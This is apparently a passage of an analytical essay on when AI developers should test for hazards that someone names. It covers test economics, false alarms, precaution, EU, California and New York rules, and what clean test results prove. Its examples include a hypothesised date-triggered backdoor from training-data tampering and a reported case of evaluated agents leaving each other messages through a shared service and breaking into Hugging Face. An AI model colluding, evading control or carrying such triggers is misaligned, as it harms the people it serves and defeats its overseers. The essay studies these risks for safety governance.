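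For some hazards, the test itself could do harm. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, take no position on whether AI could cause human extinction. They point out that people shouldn't test this by experiment unless they are already confident that it couldn't, and that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI. Less extreme tests can go wrong too. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. When deciding whether to run a test, a team should weigh the harm it expects the test to cause.

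The rule is less precise than it looks because its result depends on rough estimates of probability and damage. The test for Note A is worthwhile only if the chance of steering is at least 1.25%. Before the reviewer wrote, the team would have put that chance at 1%, and the test would have been worth only $16,000. Her evidence therefore changes the decision, provided the team has judged her reliability correctly. The test for Note B becomes worthwhile if the chance of a trigger is above one in 500, which is twenty times the original guess. Few people could be very confident that a guess about a hidden trigger is accurate to within a factor of twenty. If the damage were $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the test would be worth $100,000 even at the original guess of one in 10,000.

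A company that wants to avoid a test can estimate the hazard's probability at 1% instead of 5%. It can also count only its own losses. In Note A, users pay for the steering, while the company pays for the test and might earn commission from the steering. One partial remedy is to publish the probability at which the decision would change. Outsiders may not know whether the right figure for steering is 3% or 8%, but they can argue about whether it is above 1.25%.

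### Two hundred tests

A team that tested for every hazard anyone mentioned would have to deal with false alarms as well as the cost. Suppose it runs 200 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the hazard is absent. Even if none of the hazards is present, the team should expect about ten alarms (200 × 0.05), and the chance of no alarms is about one in 29,000.

Now suppose that two of the 200 hazards are real and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real hazard. The team should expect 1.6 true alarms and 9.9 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is true. The tests cost $4 million at $20,000 each, and someone then has to investigate eleven or twelve alarms. If the first six are false, the staff may investigate the seventh less carefully.

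The team can reduce false alarms by repeating each test that raised an alarm, which takes only a dozen extra tests. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, about half a false alarm and 1.3 true ones will remain on average. Repetition doesn't help if the test itself is at fault. A badly worded question that makes every assistant appear to favour airlines will do so again.

The team could instead demand stronger evidence before it counts a result as an alarm, but it would then miss more real hazards. Which error to prefer depends on how much harm each one does. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent. For Note A, missing a slight bias might be better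 than investigating ten false alarms about it. Ten false alarms would be well worth investigating to catch an AI model that was about to help someone start an epidemic.

### When people can't undo the harm

Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar" for this principle. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering, and he thinks its editors overlooked the principle.

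The rule for valuing tests partly allows for this, since a bigger loss makes a test more valuable. But under the rule, a catastrophe differs from an ordinary loss only in size. If the team misses the steering in Note A, it can apologise, refund customers and write a better test. After an irreversible disaster, there may be nobody left to respond and no chance to try again. Someone who cares about that difference would accept tests and safeguards that the simple rule would not justify.

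Price uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to show what can happen when managers ignore a warning. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, advised against launching in freezing weather because the seals might fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded with seven people on board. NASA's management had told investigators that it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about one in 100. A safety measure would have looked a thousand times less valuable under the first figure than under the second.

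If a tiny probability of a sufficiently large harm is enough to justify a precaution, anyone can justify one by describing such a harm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts the objection as reasonable, and says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that it isn't relevant to the debate about AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

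That is a good answer for the leading AI scientists whose warnings Price had in mind. It doesn't apply to Note B, because its author claims no probability and has no expertise about 2040. Price's threshold is also for taking a risk seriously, which needn't involve a test. The team can take Note B seriously by screening it and deciding on a safeguard. It has reason to do both even if no law or safety standard requires it, though some may require more formal screening.

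Precautions can also do harm that people can't always undo. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who had sex with men from ever donating blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Hansson reports that blood tests later made lifelong bans unnecessary, but many countries still had them as of 2020, which made donors scarcer and may have encouraged prejudice. Researchers in genetic engineering did better at first. They voluntarily paused some experiments in July 1974, studied the dangers, and resumed with safeguards after a conference in February 1975. Even so, activists still describe the technology as largely unknown. A company that adds a test because of one frightening email may likewise find it hard to drop later, since people don't want to be responsible for removing a safety measure.

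### Black holes and cosmic rays

Physicists have faced far-fetched hazards that they couldn't test for. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), people raised concerns in 1999 that RHIC, a particle collider about to start up on Long Island, might create black holes, and the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible. Another worry was that a collider might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. The obvious way to test for either hazard was to switch on the machine, but critics feared that doing so would cause the disaster.

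The same worries arose about the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider at CERN. CERN's management asked a panel of independent experts for a safety report, which came out in 2003, and commissioned a review of it shortly before the collider started. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, set out to consider every speculative scenario in the scientific literature that raised a safety issue, but they tested for none of these hazards by experiment. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, so critics had some reason to want a second opinion.

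Their main argument comes from cosmic rays, particles that fly through space and sometimes hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. Ellis and colleagues calculate that these collisions on Earth already amount to about 100,000 complete Large Hadron Collider programmes, and the planet still exists. Across the visible universe, the figure is about 10<sup>31</sup>. There should be far fewer planets and stars if such collisions could destroy them.

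This argument has a gap. Whatever a cosmic ray creates usually keeps moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while something created in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answer that most black holes from either source would carry an electric charge, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays. Very dense stars, such as white dwarfs, would have stopped even the uncharged ones, and those stars have survived too. This evidence is a much better answer than dismissing the hazard because it sounds implausible.

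Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, object that an argument for safety may itself be wrong. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, they give the full probability as

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The risk of disaster from a flawed argument is then one in a million. Adding the report's estimate of one in a billion barely changes that figure, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

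This makes extremely small figures suspicious. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's reviewers, told a conference that the probability of a black-hole disaster was below 10<sup>-40</sup>. The chance that somebody has made a mistake is far greater. Even scientists working on dangerous projects make large mistakes. Ord and colleagues note that the designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen.

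The safety argument for RHIC contained a flaw. An influential analysis had used cosmic rays to put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around thirty steps in it, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone left to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate. The conclusion apparently held despite the flaw, but nobody knew that it would when RHIC started.

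For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They concede that nobody knows that chance, but think it would be overconfident to put it so low without further argument. Hansson, by contrast, thinks the constant bombardment by cosmic rays was a major reason people could dismiss the worry. The collider has since run for years without causing a disaster, but this is the kind of evidence Tegmark and Bostrom warned about.

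Ord and colleagues say the objection gives no reason to worry about dropping a pencil, even though nobody can be certain that doing so won't end the world. They argue that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of causing that, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. This is in effect Hansson's test of alternative causes. They also say that a second, independent argument can reduce the risk that remains if the first is wrong. CERN gave three arguments against dangerous black holes: they would decay at once; if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge and so would have stopped inside the Earth long ago; and if they were both stable and uncharged, old stars would not have survived them.

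The team can also answer Note B by argument, but it has no evidence as strong as billions of years of cosmic rays, because its model is new. Suppose it checks who had access to the training data, finds no sign of tampering and concludes that the chance of a trigger is one in a million. If there is a one in ten chance that this reasoning is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of a trigger when the reasoning is flawed, the overall chance is about one in 10,000. Withdrawing the model in 2032 would add a second layer of protection that doesn't depend on the team having been right about the training data.

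## Do laws and safety standards turn a named hazard into a duty?

A company can agree that a test is worth running and still not run it, unless someone can require it to. Several governments have recently written rules about AI hazards, and engineers have long had standards for handling hazards. Naming a hazard leads to a test under some of these rules and to an analysis, a written answer or nothing under others, and much depends on who named it.

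The AI rules cover only the companies that train the largest models. The European Union presumes that a model is risky enough for its strictest rules if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher and reserve most duties for developers with revenues above $500 million a year. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the American threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A travel firm that built its chat assistant on somebody else's model would generally have no duties under these rules. The example therefore assumes that the company trained its own model and is large enough for all the rules to apply.

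### Europe's four compulsory hazards

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* summarises the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread widely. This definition is very broad, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to work out the details in a code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that the Code is voluntary and that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

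The part of the Code that matters here is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It uses "risk" for what a safety engineer would often call a hazard, and it specifies four that every signatory must address:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or to cause accidents with such materials;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
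- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Signatories must test for each hazard named in the Code, whether or not they find it plausible. For each one, they have to write scenarios of how the harm might happen, gather relevant information, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring after release. The evaluations must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours".

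They also have to define measurable levels of risk for each of the four compulsory hazards, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. The Code lets a company use different criteria where such levels aren't suitable, but only for other hazards. OpenAI's governance framework has no risk tiers for harmful manipulation, so it falls short of the Code's plain wording. OpenAI could reply that the Code is voluntary and that it satisfies the Act by other means, or that nobody yet knows how to define a sensible tier for manipulation. The second reply is somewhat persuasive, because a company that must define a tier can define a useless one, such as "the model changes the vote of nine people in ten".

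Note B describes one way in which people might lose control of a model, so the company would have to analyse the general hazard even if the reviewer had never written. It wouldn't necessarily have to run a test that tells the model the year is 2041. Signatories choose an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, so a company could reasonably write one scenario about hidden triggers without choosing a year. The Code lists reviewing training data for signs of poisoning or tampering as one way to gather information, which would probably be more useful for Note B than a test with a false date.

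It is harder to say whether Note A belongs under harmful manipulation. The assistant influences many people, over the course of a conversation and without their noticing, and the Code mentions all of these features. But the steering isn't "strategic" if it is an accident of how the model handles context. The case for calling it manipulation would be much stronger if the company earned commission on the bookings and had trained the assistant to increase them.

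### Adding a hazard to the European list

If Note A isn't one of the compulsory hazards, the company still has to consider whether it is another kind of systemic risk. Signatories list candidates, examine their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. The drafters suggest candidates ranging from major accidents to privacy and animal welfare. They also include risks to public mental health, so a signatory could hardly overlook users' emotional reliance on chatbots.

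At this stage, signatories must consider any hazard raised by the AI Office (the Commission's regulator for these models), the EU's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or another body that the AI Office endorses for the purpose. An outside reviewer has no such standing, but signatories must also consider relevant information about the model itself and about similar models, including incidents and near misses. If the reviewer attached ten conversations in which the assistant steered her, they would count as information of that kind. If she sent only the one-sentence note, the company could argue that she had told it nothing about the model. The Code therefore comes close to Gardiner's distinction between raising a possibility and giving evidence for it, except that companies must consider a hazard raised by one of the official bodies even without evidence.

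The company can still exclude Note A when it decides which risks are systemic. Under the Code, a systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the European market, and that impact can spread at scale. Note A probably lacks the first, because a fairly weak chatbot could also favour an airline that a user mentioned. The company could therefore skip testing, even if millions of people used the assistant. This restriction makes sense in a code for the most advanced models, but it excludes ordinary harms that new models share with old ones.

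If the company drops Note A, it may not have to tell anyone why. Its report to the AI Office must describe how it identified risks and justify its account of the ones it found. The company must also keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks. But the Code doesn't expressly require a list of rejected hazards with a reason for each, and an official who had never heard of Note A would be unlikely to ask about it.

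Naming a hazard in general terms also gives companies little guidance on what to test. The Code lists "colluding" with other AI systems among the tendencies from which a systemic risk might arise. It had therefore named a general version of what OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. But a company reading that entry might have thought of two sales bots fixing a price. It would have needed more imagination to check whether agents in separate test environments could leave each other messages through a shared software service.

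After release, a company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined its case for treating the risks as acceptable. Such events include a near miss involving its own model or a similar one. So if a competitor discovered a date trigger in a model with much the same training data, the team would have to revisit Note B, and it would then know what kind of trigger to look for.

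### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The copy in the legal archive AGORA, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

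- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risk from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

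Note A falls far outside this definition. Suppose the steering were much worse than in the earlier example and cost ten million users $200 each. The total would be $2 billion, but the company could argue that these were ten million small incidents, and that recommending an overpriced hotel isn't theft. The definition also doesn't mention manipulation, so California's law can entirely exclude a hazard that every signatory must test for in Europe.

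Note B might involve a model evading control and killing thousands of people, but it is unclear whether that risk is "foreseeable and material", and the law defines neither word. Foreseeable harm is usually harm that a competent person could have expected, and anybody can write down something that no competent person would expect. So the trigger isn't necessarily foreseeable just because the reviewer wrote about it, though one could argue otherwise. A guess with no evidence behind it probably isn't a material risk either. On this reading, writing the note doesn't bring the trigger within the definition, and deleting it wouldn't exclude a trigger that a competent team should have thought of anyway. In this respect the law is closer to Lewis's Rule of Belief than to his Rule of Attention, because it depends on the evidence rather than on what somebody happened to mention.

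Even for a risk that clearly meets the definition, SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law leaves most of the framework's content to them. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of the assessments they carried out under that framework, including the results.

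The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and adds no hazards to the list. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to describe "in detail" how they handle the matters in their frameworks, whereas California requires them to describe only their approach. They will also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

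California's SB 53 names cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, but Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this a mistake. The break-in probably fell below the law's severity threshold, since it apparently killed and injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is open to dispute. Signatories of the European Code, by contrast, must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

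Lawmakers can correct such gaps if somebody has the job of looking for them. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's AI office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in its annual reports from 2028. The experts who drafted the European chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also said that following the latest developments in AI was "nobody's job" because the AI Office's staff were so busy with deadlines, and they asked for a team to do it.

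State law may soon change. In February 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described a December 2025 federal order as a threat to SB 53. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported on 18 November that California had instead recommended further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

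### When a company binds itself

A hazard outside the statutory definition can still matter in California if the company has promised to deal with it, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the penalty will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that wrote "we will screen every hazard that anyone sends us" into its framework would therefore have something close to a legal duty to screen the hazards in the reviewer's emails, at least where they concern catastrophic risks.

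Few companies will want to write that. Suppose one does, receives 500 notes in a year and loses five of them. If a court treated each lost note as a separate violation, the company could owe $5 million. A competitor that writes instead that it takes advice from outside experts "where appropriate", as OpenAI does, could lose all 500 notes and still claim that it had complied. The first company would therefore risk a penalty that its competitor might avoid, despite handling its notes more carefully.

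The penalties are small enough that this shouldn't worry companies much. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large developer, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. But lawyers tend to advise companies against making promises they don't have to make, and the bad publicity from breaking one could cost more than the fine. New York's requirement of detail should make it harder to write a framework too vague to violate. Both states also require a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company can withdraw a promise to screen hazards only if it does so publicly.

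Illinois has gone further. Its law, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires annual independent third-party audits of large developers. An auditor could ask to see what happened to a sample of the 500 notes. It is unclear whether auditors will do this, and a vague framework would give them little to check against.

### What a screening record should contain

Engineers usually separate the steps that these laws combine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence in general risk-management standards: setting the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk, identifying what could go wrong, analysing how likely and severe it is, judging it against the criteria, and reducing the risk if necessary. Naming a hazard is part of the identification step and leads to analysis, for which the standards allow testing or other methods.

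The order matters because people who set the criteria after reading a note can choose ones that the note fails. The choice of standard matters too. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the good or bad effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a company that earns commission on bookings might see steering as an opportunity. ISO/IEC's guide for safety standards is about harm to people, so the same steering counts against the assistant. Ziosi and colleagues give the safety guide priority for AI. They also warn that the safety practices emerging at AI companies often diverge from established risk management.

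For the reviewer's two notes, a screening record might look like this, using the invented figures from before:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant favours companies that the user named earlier | The model behaves harmfully after a date in 2040 |
| Evidence | A plausible mechanism, and a reviewer who is right about one time in 20 | None |
| Likely harm | $200,000 a year, which the company could refund | Very large, perhaps irreversible |
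| Would a test reveal it? | Probably (80%) | Hardly ever (1%) |
| Decision | Test before release | No test. Check who had access to the training data, and withdraw the model by 2032 |
| Who is responsible | Head of evaluation, within ten days | Head of operations, who announces the withdrawal date at release |
| Reopen if | Users complain, or the assistant gets a longer memory | Anyone finds signs of tampering, or a better way to detect triggers |

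The last two rows are the easiest to leave out. Without them, the entry for Note A might read "open, further work required", and an outsider might assume that somebody was working on the problem. But if the entry has no owner and no deadline, the company could release the assistant, and then its next version, with the entry still open. It would still have complied with a rule that every named hazard must go into the log. A better rule would forbid release until somebody had made a decision on every entry, even if the decision was to do nothing.

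Under the European Code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety for problems such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do. The margin must also allow for how accurate similar assessments have been, which a company can't know unless it has kept its old records and checked them.

### Does a duty discourage people from writing hazards down?

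A law that required companies to test for every hazard in their records could discourage them from recording hazards. Suppose an engineer thinks of a new hazard a week before release. Putting it in an email could delay the release by a month, so her manager might ask her to phone instead. The company would then have fewer hazards on file and know less about its own model, and an inspector who read the file would be wrongly reassured. If the law imposed no duty at all, she could send the email without risking a delay, but her manager could delete it.

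The European Code gives companies a reason to decide that a borderline hazard isn't a systemic risk. Once a company classifies a hazard as systemic, it must write scenarios, run state-of-the-art evaluations, make estimates and monitor the model after release. Companies have no such reason with the four compulsory hazards, because they must do this work for them regardless. This is a good argument for having regulators name the hazards they care about most, but regulators will be slow to name new ones, and the people best placed to notice those work at the companies.

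Lawmakers in California and New York have tried to make it safer for companies to be candid. They prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that wrote "we considered a date trigger and judged it very unlikely" would therefore not break the rule merely because the trigger turned out to exist. Its position would be much worse if it published the same sentence after its own staff had found signs of tampering. The exemption gives companies a reason to record what they knew and why they reached their decision.

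Confidentiality also helps. Companies can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Californians can't use the state's public records law to obtain companies' reports of incidents or their assessments of risks from internal use. The EU's AI Office sees a company's full report, while the public gets at most a summary. Signatories also agree that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. These protections give a company less to lose by telling the government about a hazard, but journalists, customers and the reviewer can't see whether it did.

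None of these provisions makes a company immune from lawsuits over actual harm. California's law doesn't change duties under other laws. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private individuals can't sue a company for breaking SB 53 itself, and New York's law doesn't allow such suits either. But a user who had lost money could still bring another kind of claim, and a screening record that named the steering and decided against a test might count against the company in court. A record with good reasons could equally help its defence, but a company that fears lawsuits will probably worry more about the record being used against it.

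### Who gets an answer?

A person who names a hazard may not need the company to test for it if someone has to read the report and reply. California comes closest to requiring this for certain employees. Large developers must let them report a danger anonymously, tell them each month how the investigation is going and what the company has done, and share the reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter. If an employer punishes someone for a protected report, the employee can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

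These rights cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer who works on the assistant's memory and notices something alarming may not qualify. California's general protection would still cover her if she reported a violation of the law, but a hazard needn't violate any law. Even a qualifying employee must believe in good faith that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Note A would not meet that standard, and Note B is not very specific.

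The timetable is also slow. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If someone had used the internal channel on the day of the discovery, the first monthly update could have arrived more than two weeks after the attack started. The quarterly report to directors might have come later still. Such a rule may stop a company from forgetting a warning, but when a warning is urgent, staff need the power to stop the evaluation themselves.

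Outsiders have even fewer rights. When a developer in California releases a model, it must publish a way for people to contact it, so the reviewer could send in her notes, but the law doesn't require anyone to answer them. She could also write to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only about an incident that has already happened. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

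She would be better off under the European Code if the company had accepted her as an independent external evaluator. Signatories agree not to retaliate against such evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential data. The company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. She could then publish Note A together with her ten conversations. The company might still decline to test for steering, but its customers would know that it had been asked to.

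From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary, without names, of the employee reports the office has reviewed. This should give outsiders some idea of what employees warn the state about. It won't cover warnings that stayed inside a company or came from people like the reviewer, so nobody can use it to work out how many named hazards companies set aside.

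## Can passing a test suite show that an unlisted hazard is absent?

A company that tests for every hazard it hears about still has no test for one that nobody has mentioned. Suppose the team tests the chat assistant for forty hazards and finds none. A customer may also want to know about a forty-first that nobody thought to list. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests as measuring known risks. Such tests might still expose an unknown risk by accident, so a clean result can be evidence that the risk is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the tests were to expose the risk if it were present.

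### What a clean result does to the odds

Let π be the probability that a hazard is present before anyone runs the tests, and let β be their detection power. Assume for simplicity that the tests never raise a false alarm. The team can then get a clean result in two ways. Either the hazard is absent, which has probability 1 − π, or it is present and the tests miss it, which has probability π(1 − β). To find the probability that the hazard is present despite a clean result, divide the second figure by the sum of the two:

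> P(hazard | clean result) = π(1 − β) / (1 − πβ).

If π is 10%, the results are:

| Detection power | Probability of the hazard after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The figures invented earlier for Note A were a 5% chance of steering and a detection power of 80%. With those figures, a clean result lowers the chance of steering to about 1%, where it stood before the reviewer wrote the note. For Note B, a clean result leaves the chance of a trigger at about one in 10,000, almost unchanged, because the detection power is only 1%.

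For an unlisted hazard, β is the chance that the team would happen to find it. A test conversation has to bring out the harm, and the grader has to detect it. Suppose the assistant invents a refund policy in one conversation in 500. The team's 600 conversations about steering would include at least one invented policy about 70% of the time, but a program that only counts company names won't flag it. If staff also read one transcript in ten and would recognise an invented policy, the team has only an 11% chance of finding the fault. A clean result would then lower the probability of the fault from 10% to 9%. If staff had read every transcript, it would have fallen to 3%.

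The problem is worse when there are many possible unlisted hazards. If there are fifty, each independently with a 1% chance of being present, the chance that at least one is present is 39%. If the tests have a 10% chance of detecting each one that is present, a clean result reduces that figure only to 36%, even though the same result may be good evidence against every hazard on the list.

Nobody knows π or β for a hazard that nobody has described. The team could plant faults in a copy of the assistant and count how many its tests find, but it could only plant faults that somebody had already thought of. The philosopher Deborah Mayo avoids part of this difficulty in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have exposed a flaw in the claim if one existed. People can judge this without agreeing on π.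 Two evaluators with very different estimates of the chance of a date trigger can both accept that telling the model it is 2041 is a poor test for one.

A claim can therefore be probable but badly tested. After clean results on both notes, a date trigger is less likely than steering, but only because the team guessed a low probability for the trigger at the start. A customer deciding whether to use the assistant may care only about the final probability, but she should still know that one figure comes largely from a test and the other from a guess. Burden (2024) warns in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that flawed evaluations can make people overconfident that a system lacks a bad characteristic, such as bias or deceptive behaviour.

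### Three thousand clean runs

Evaluators can learn something about unnamed hazards if their graders look for anything wrong instead of one particular fault. Suppose graders read 3,000 of the assistant's conversations this way and find nothing to object to. If something goes wrong with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance that all n conversations are clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur's figure of 299 clean trials for a fault that turns up once in a hundred is an example.

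With 3,000 clean conversations, the team can be 95% confident that the rate of bad conversations is below about one in 1,000. If the assistant has 10 million uses a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 10,000 bad conversations daily. To be equally confident that the rate is below about one a day, the team would need 30 million clean conversations.

The bound is unusually useful here because it covers even faults with no name, provided the readers would recognise them. Someone who reads a single conversation in which the assistant recommends a hotel can't tell that it would have recommended a cheaper one if the user had named a different airline. The team could discover the steering in Note A only because it compared pairs of conversations. If readers notice a fault in one of every hundred conversations where it occurs, 3,000 conversations in which they notice no fault show only that it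 occurs in fewer than about one in ten.

The limit also depends on how many of the tests are independent. If the team wrote thirty scenarios and ran each one a hundred times, it has 3,000 transcripts but perhaps only thirty independent chances of finding a situation that causes trouble. At worst, the limit is then 10% of situations instead of 0.1% of conversations.

### Failures that turned up only once

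The failures that testers find can be used to estimate the chance that their next attempt will reveal a new kind. I. J. Good published a method for doing this in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the basic idea. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of attempts. If testers make 2,000 attempts to get the assistant to misbehave, and twelve kinds of failure each appear exactly once, the estimate is 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

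To see why, we can pick one of the 2,000 attempts at random and treat it as the last. It would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other attempt had shown that kind, which is true of twelve of the 2,000. The next attempt should have about the same chance of revealing a new kind, provided it comes from the same source as the others.

If ordinary use resembled the testers' attempts, about 60,000 of the 10 million daily uses would produce a kind of failure the team had never seen. Ordinary users probably cause fewer failures than testers who are trying to, but they may cause different ones. The estimate also rests on a count of only twelve, so the true figure could easily be a third higher or lower.

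The estimate depends on what the team counts as a kind of failure. If testers saw the assistant favour an airline once and a hotel chain once, they could record two kinds, each seen once, or one kind seen twice. The second choice gives a lower estimate from the same transcripts. The estimate also doesn't indicate how serious the next kind will be, which could be anything from a rude joke to instructions for making poison.

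### When testing doesn't resemble use

Both calculations assume the test conversations are a random sample of future use, which they rarely are. Burden explains why a bigger sample may not solve this. People can combine tasks in arbitrary ways, for example by asking a model to solve an equation through Latin poetry. If use varies in six ways, such as language and subject, with ten possibilities for each, there are a million combinations. Each additional way multiplies that number by ten, so the number of tests needed for the same coverage grows exponentially.

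Evaluators also cannot assume that a system that handles hard cases will handle easier ones. Burden asks what people should make of a chess computer that could beat the world champion but lose to an amateur. A team that tested the assistant only on complicated itineraries might miss a fault in how it handles simple ones.

Some differences between tests and use are easier to fix. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026 argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow conversations as they develop. A single-prompt test would probably miss the steering in Note A. The team could instead rerun real conversations with the new model, if users agreed. This would give the team a good sample of last month's use, though people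 might use a better assistant for things they never tried with the old one.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to produce a dangerous answer. A model's replies vary between attempts, so a query it refuses once might get a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the dangerous answer to appear.

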